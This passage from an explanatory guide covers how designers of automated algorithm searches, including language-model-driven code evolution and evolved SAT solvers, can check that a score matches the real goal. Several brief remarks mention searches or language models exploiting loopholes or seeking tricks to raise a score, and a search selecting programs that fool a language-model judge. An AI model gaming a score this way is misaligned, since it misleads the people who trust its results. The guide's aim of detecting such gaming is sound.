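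These margins are lower bounds because the comparison ended when the independent samples ran out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded runs and was still improving, while sampling had mostly levelled off. So the results don't show that evolution is useless in long searches, and stronger models might give different margins. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* supports the same conclusion, since its two simple methods matched or beat established systems in all the areas it tested.

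A reported gain over independent sampling may therefore partly reflect a larger budget. To judge the gain, a reader needs to know how many tokens each side used and how many runs the researchers chose the best result from. A designer can also take a batch of independent samples first and check how much the second half improves on the best of the first. In Oved and colleagues' data, the last doubling of the sample did not improve the best score on circle packing but improved it by 3.6% on CloudCast, the data-copying task from the previous section.

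## Checking the score against the real goal

A designer can check in four steps whether a score fits its purpose. Two steps come before the search and two come after it, and only the last needs much time or money.

### Write down the decision

The first step is to write down what decision the algorithm will support and who is harmed when it fails. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend deciding the goal of a benchmark study before anything else, because the choice of instances, algorithms, performance measures and statistics depends on it.

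At the delivery company, a dispatcher hands out the routes at six each morning. The company pays for fuel, but drivers work late if the routes take longer than planned, and customers wait if a route leaves them out. A score in kilometres accounts only for the fuel. What happens after a failed run also matters. If the dispatcher can adapt yesterday's routes, a failure does little harm. Graham and colleagues contrast a delivery service with a chip manufacturer verifying a new design. The manufacturer can wait much longer for an answer, but if none comes, it has to ship an unverified chip or abandon the project.

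This step has failed if nobody can name the decision, or if the score ignores time or other resources that someone will have to spend. Even well-run competitions leave some of these out. In the 2025 SAT Competition, a solver that declared a formula unsatisfiable also had to supply a proof. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives the time limits as 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 for the program that checks the proof. The ranking didn't include the checking time, so an answer could count as fast even if its proof took ten hours to check. The organisers asked whether a future track should combine the two times.

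### Score a panel of known algorithms

Before the search, the designer should score a handful of algorithms whose merits are already known and compare the result with an expert's ranking. The delivery company's panel could include:

- its present program
- the same program after some quick parameter tuning
- a respected program from elsewhere
- a trivial program that visits the addresses in the order in which the orders arrived
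- a program that returns an empty route
- a program that skips remote addresses

The expert should rank the programs before seeing any scores. If a bad program then scores near the top, or two programs that the expert can easily tell apart get the same score, the designer has to find out why before starting the search. With the penalty of 25 points per missed address from the section on combining results, the program that skips remote addresses could well come first, and scoring the panel would show this within minutes.

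It is easy to forget to compare a new algorithm with a tuned version of the existing program. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, which edit whole programs and test their own changes, to improve existing solvers, including EAX, a complex solver for the travelling salesman problem. The agents improved EAX, but by no more than a simple parameter adjustment would have. Anyone comparing the new version only with the original EAX would have credited the redesign with a gain that tuning could match.

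The respected outside program has to be strong. Solvers that the agents wrote from scratch beat the human-designed algorithms in the comparison on a factory scheduling problem, but remained far behind the best expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem.

### Rescore the logged candidates

After the search, the designer can apply other defensible scores to the stored results and count how often the winner changes. This requires storing more than one number per candidate. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to return granular scores as well as the total, and to record the type of each failure for later analysis. The designer should list the alternative scores before looking at the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to prefer whichever score favours a promising candidate.

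Suppose the delivery company does this for its three leading programs. The figures are daily costs in dollars.

| Program | Average cost | Average cost, counting late deliveries double | Average cost on the busiest tenth of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| B | 1,005 | 1,060 | 1,250 |
| C | 1,040 | 1,055 | 1,240 |

A wins under the first score and C under the other two, so the choice of score matters. How much it matters depends on the size of the cost differences, not on how often the winner changes. C costs 4% more than A on average, but A costs 13% more than C on the busiest mornings. B never wins but is always within 1% of the best, so the company should probably choose B if it can't decide between the three scores.

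The official results of the 2025 SAT Competition can be rescored in the same way. AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track under PAR-2 and also solved the most instances of the top three, 327 out of 400. Its advantage came from satisfiable formulas, of which it solved 173, ten more than the runner-up, Kissat-public. It solved 154 unsatisfiable formulas, while the solver CaDiCaL solved 161. Proving that a design has no faults usually means showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, so an engineer who mainly wants such proofs would do better with CaDiCaL.

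In the parallel track, the winner on satisfiable formulas solved 171 of them, and the third-placed solver solved 172. Judging from the published totals, the third-placed solver would have ranked above the winner under PAR-10.

If the winner changes often, the designer has to go back to the first step and decide which score describes the user's needs. A winner that never changes is reassuring only about the candidates in the log, because the search may have dropped a candidate early that another score would have ranked first, as in the example of P, Q and R.

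### Measure the leaders directly

The last step is to measure the leading candidates on the real goal. As the example of proxies X and Y showed, a score that correlates well with the real goal over all candidates can still lead to a poor choice among the leaders, where the correlation can be weaker.

Suppose score and goal are jointly normal with correlation r, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The goal then equals r times the score plus an independent error with variance 1 − r². Keeping only the top candidates makes their scores more alike but leaves the error as large as before. If s is the standard deviation of the scores that remain, then

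correlation among the leaders = r × s / √(r² × s² + 1 − r²)

For the top 1% of a normal distribution, s is 0.311. With r = 0.9, the formula gives 0.280 / 0.518, or about 0.54.

| Correlation over all candidates | Among the top 10% by score | Among the top 1% | Among the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

If the score and the real goal have a correlation of r = 0.9, the higher-scoring of two random candidates is better on the real goal about 86% of the time. If both candidates come from the top 1%, that falls to about two thirds. So a designer who tests the score on a random sample of candidates, most of them mediocre, will trust it too much when choosing among the best ones.

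Measuring a few of the highest-scoring candidates on the real goal recovers most of the loss from this weak correlation. With 1,000 candidates, the highest scorer is on average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean on the real goal. If the designer measures the ten highest scorers exactly and takes the best, that candidate averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Measuring all 1,000 would give 3.24. The gain is smaller if the measurements are noisy.

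To measure how well the score agrees with the real goal, the designer can take every pair of leaders and count how often the two rank the same one higher. Ten leaders make 45 pairs. A score that is right two thirds of the time would order about 30 of them correctly, while random guessing would average 22 or 23. Chance can easily produce two-thirds agreement with ten candidates, but rarely would with fifty. When only a few measurements are possible, it is more useful to check how far the top scorer falls short of the best measured candidate on the real goal. A large shortfall means the score isn't precise enough for the final choice. If many leaders are in the wrong order, the designer should repair the score and search again, since the search has probably discarded good candidates for the same reason.

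Direct measurement can begin without risk to customers. The delivery company can run the new program every morning alongside the old one and have the dispatcher compare the routes, while the drivers still follow the old ones. It can then use the new routes at some randomly chosen depots. If the daily difference in cost between the programs has a standard deviation of 5%, the company needs about 196 mornings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 1%. With ten independent depots, it needs about 20 mornings.

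### Google's data centres

Google has published one case in which it followed a score all the way into daily use. When a machine in a data centre runs out of memory, for example, the rest of its processor capacity goes to waste. The scheduling rule that Novikov and colleagues evolved with a simulator, mentioned earlier, reduces this waste. For each waiting job, the rule gives every suitable machine a priority, and Google's scheduler, Borg, generally picks the machine with the highest. If the job would take a share c of the machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the priority is

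−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they aren't, so the rule favours machines on which the job takes similar shares of both resources. A machine gets −3 if the job takes half of its processor capacity and half of its memory, but −5.25 if the job takes 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory.

The simulator tested each rule on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Google then tried the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule there, and Google introduced it in all its data centres. Google then measured its average gain in production, which was the 0.7% of computing resources mentioned earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year.

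Two features of the rule made this step less risky. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. It is also a one-line formula that engineers can read, which was one reason for choosing it over a system trained by deep reinforcement learning.

The production figures confirmed the simulator's results for the winner. They cover only one new rule, though, so they don't show whether the simulator ranked the leading rules in the right order.

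Two other results from the same researchers show how much smaller a gain can be when measured by the real goal instead of the score. AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication program 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, but the software used in later design stages found the same improvement independently.

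### SAT solvers modified by language models

The annual SAT competitions provide new instances, so they are a natural test for solvers evolved on old ones. *AutoSAT*, which had language models rewrite a solver's heuristics, beat the solver MiniSat and its tuned variants on 12 of 19 datasets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language models revise entire solvers. They began with five solvers from the 2024 competition and tested each new version on that year's 400 instances. One round of tests took about an hour on 800 processors. Over 70 rounds, their checks rejected 15 versions that crashed or failed validation.

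Yu and colleagues report that changing the score changed which formulas the solvers improved on. In the early rounds, which mainly rewarded the number of instances solved, the solvers got better at unsatisfiable formulas. Later the models also received PAR-2 scores and the number of instances solved within various time limits, and the improvement shifted to satisfiable formulas. This isn't a controlled comparison, because several measures changed and the later rounds started from better solvers. The team withheld PAR-2 until after round 33 so that the models would improve solving in general instead of looking for tricks to raise the competition score.

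They then ran their best solvers on the 2025 competition's instances, alongside the two official leaders.

| Solver | Solved in the official competition | Solved in Yu and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved solver | – | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 331 |

On Yu and colleagues' machines, the evolved solver solved 13 more instances than the official winner. Comparing its 347 with the official 327 would give a lead of 20, but the official leaders also solved more instances on these machines than in the competition. Memory may be one reason, since the competition's new machines had only 30 GB and several runs crashed there.

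Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed. But *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists one of them, AE-Kissat-MAB, among the solvers that language models helped to optimise. If language models did help, the comparison doesn't show them beating purely human work.

Green and colleagues had a coding agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent's score was PAR-2 on 80% of a family's formulas. The evaluator also ran every solver on the other 20% but never showed the agent those results. Each solver cost $37 on average.

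On each family, Green and colleagues compared the new solver with the best result from four past competition winners. The new solvers were 12 times as fast by the geometric mean, but only 5 times as fast when the time included checking the answers, as it must for a user who has to trust them.

Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred of their prototypes into one general solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. According to SAtRes, satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track overall.

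Doing well in a later competition is good evidence that a solver works on new formulas, but it is no evidence that PAR-2 was the right score, because the competition also uses PAR-2. Only someone who runs the solver on their own work can find out whether PAR-2 was the right score for it.

### Using a jury instead of a formula

People can also compare algorithms without a formula, as the jury at the 2022 Mixed Integer Programming Workshop did. A jury can consider several goals at once without fixing their weights in advance. It can value a new idea that isn't yet fast, overlook a failure with a trivial cause, and refuse to reward an entry that exploits a loophole.

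With a jury, entrants don't know exactly what to aim for, and outsiders can't recompute the result. Jurors may also favour methods or colleagues they know, although hiding the entrants' names would help.

A human jury would take too much time to use inside an automated search. If three jurors spent ten minutes each on every program, judging the 20,000 programs from one search would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A language model could judge them fast enough, but its verdicts would be another score, and the search could select programs that earn high scores without meeting the real goal.

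A jury can still rank the panel of known algorithms before the search and choose among the last five or ten candidates once direct measurements are available. The company then needs a formula only to narrow thousands of candidates to those few, so the formula doesn't have to decide every close comparison.

### What to disclose

People who didn't run a search can judge its result only from what its authors publish. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues ask for exact descriptions of the algorithms and instances, and want authors to mark any claim about other instances as a generalisation. For an automated search, the published account should also cover:

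- **The score.** This means the complete formula, the captime, the memory limit, the hardware and the treatment of failures. Yu and colleagues, for example, define PAR-2 with a penalty factor of 2 but also write that each timeout costs 5,000 seconds. That is the captime itself, which would make the score PAR-1.
- **Changes to the score.** A reader who sees only the final version can't tell how many others the designers tried.
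- **The size of the search.** Readers need the number of candidates, runs and tokens, and the rule for choosing the winner, to estimate how much of its lead is luck.
- **The baselines.** These should include the original program after ordinary parameter tuning.
- **Held-out results.** The authors should state whether these results influenced the choice of the winner.
- **Exploits.** Readers should learn which exploits the authors found and how they dealt with them.
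- **Measurements on the real goal.** If there are none, the account should state this plainly.
- **The code and the result of every run, at least for the leading candidates.** With these, readers can apply a score that suits their own needs and see whether the same candidate still wins.
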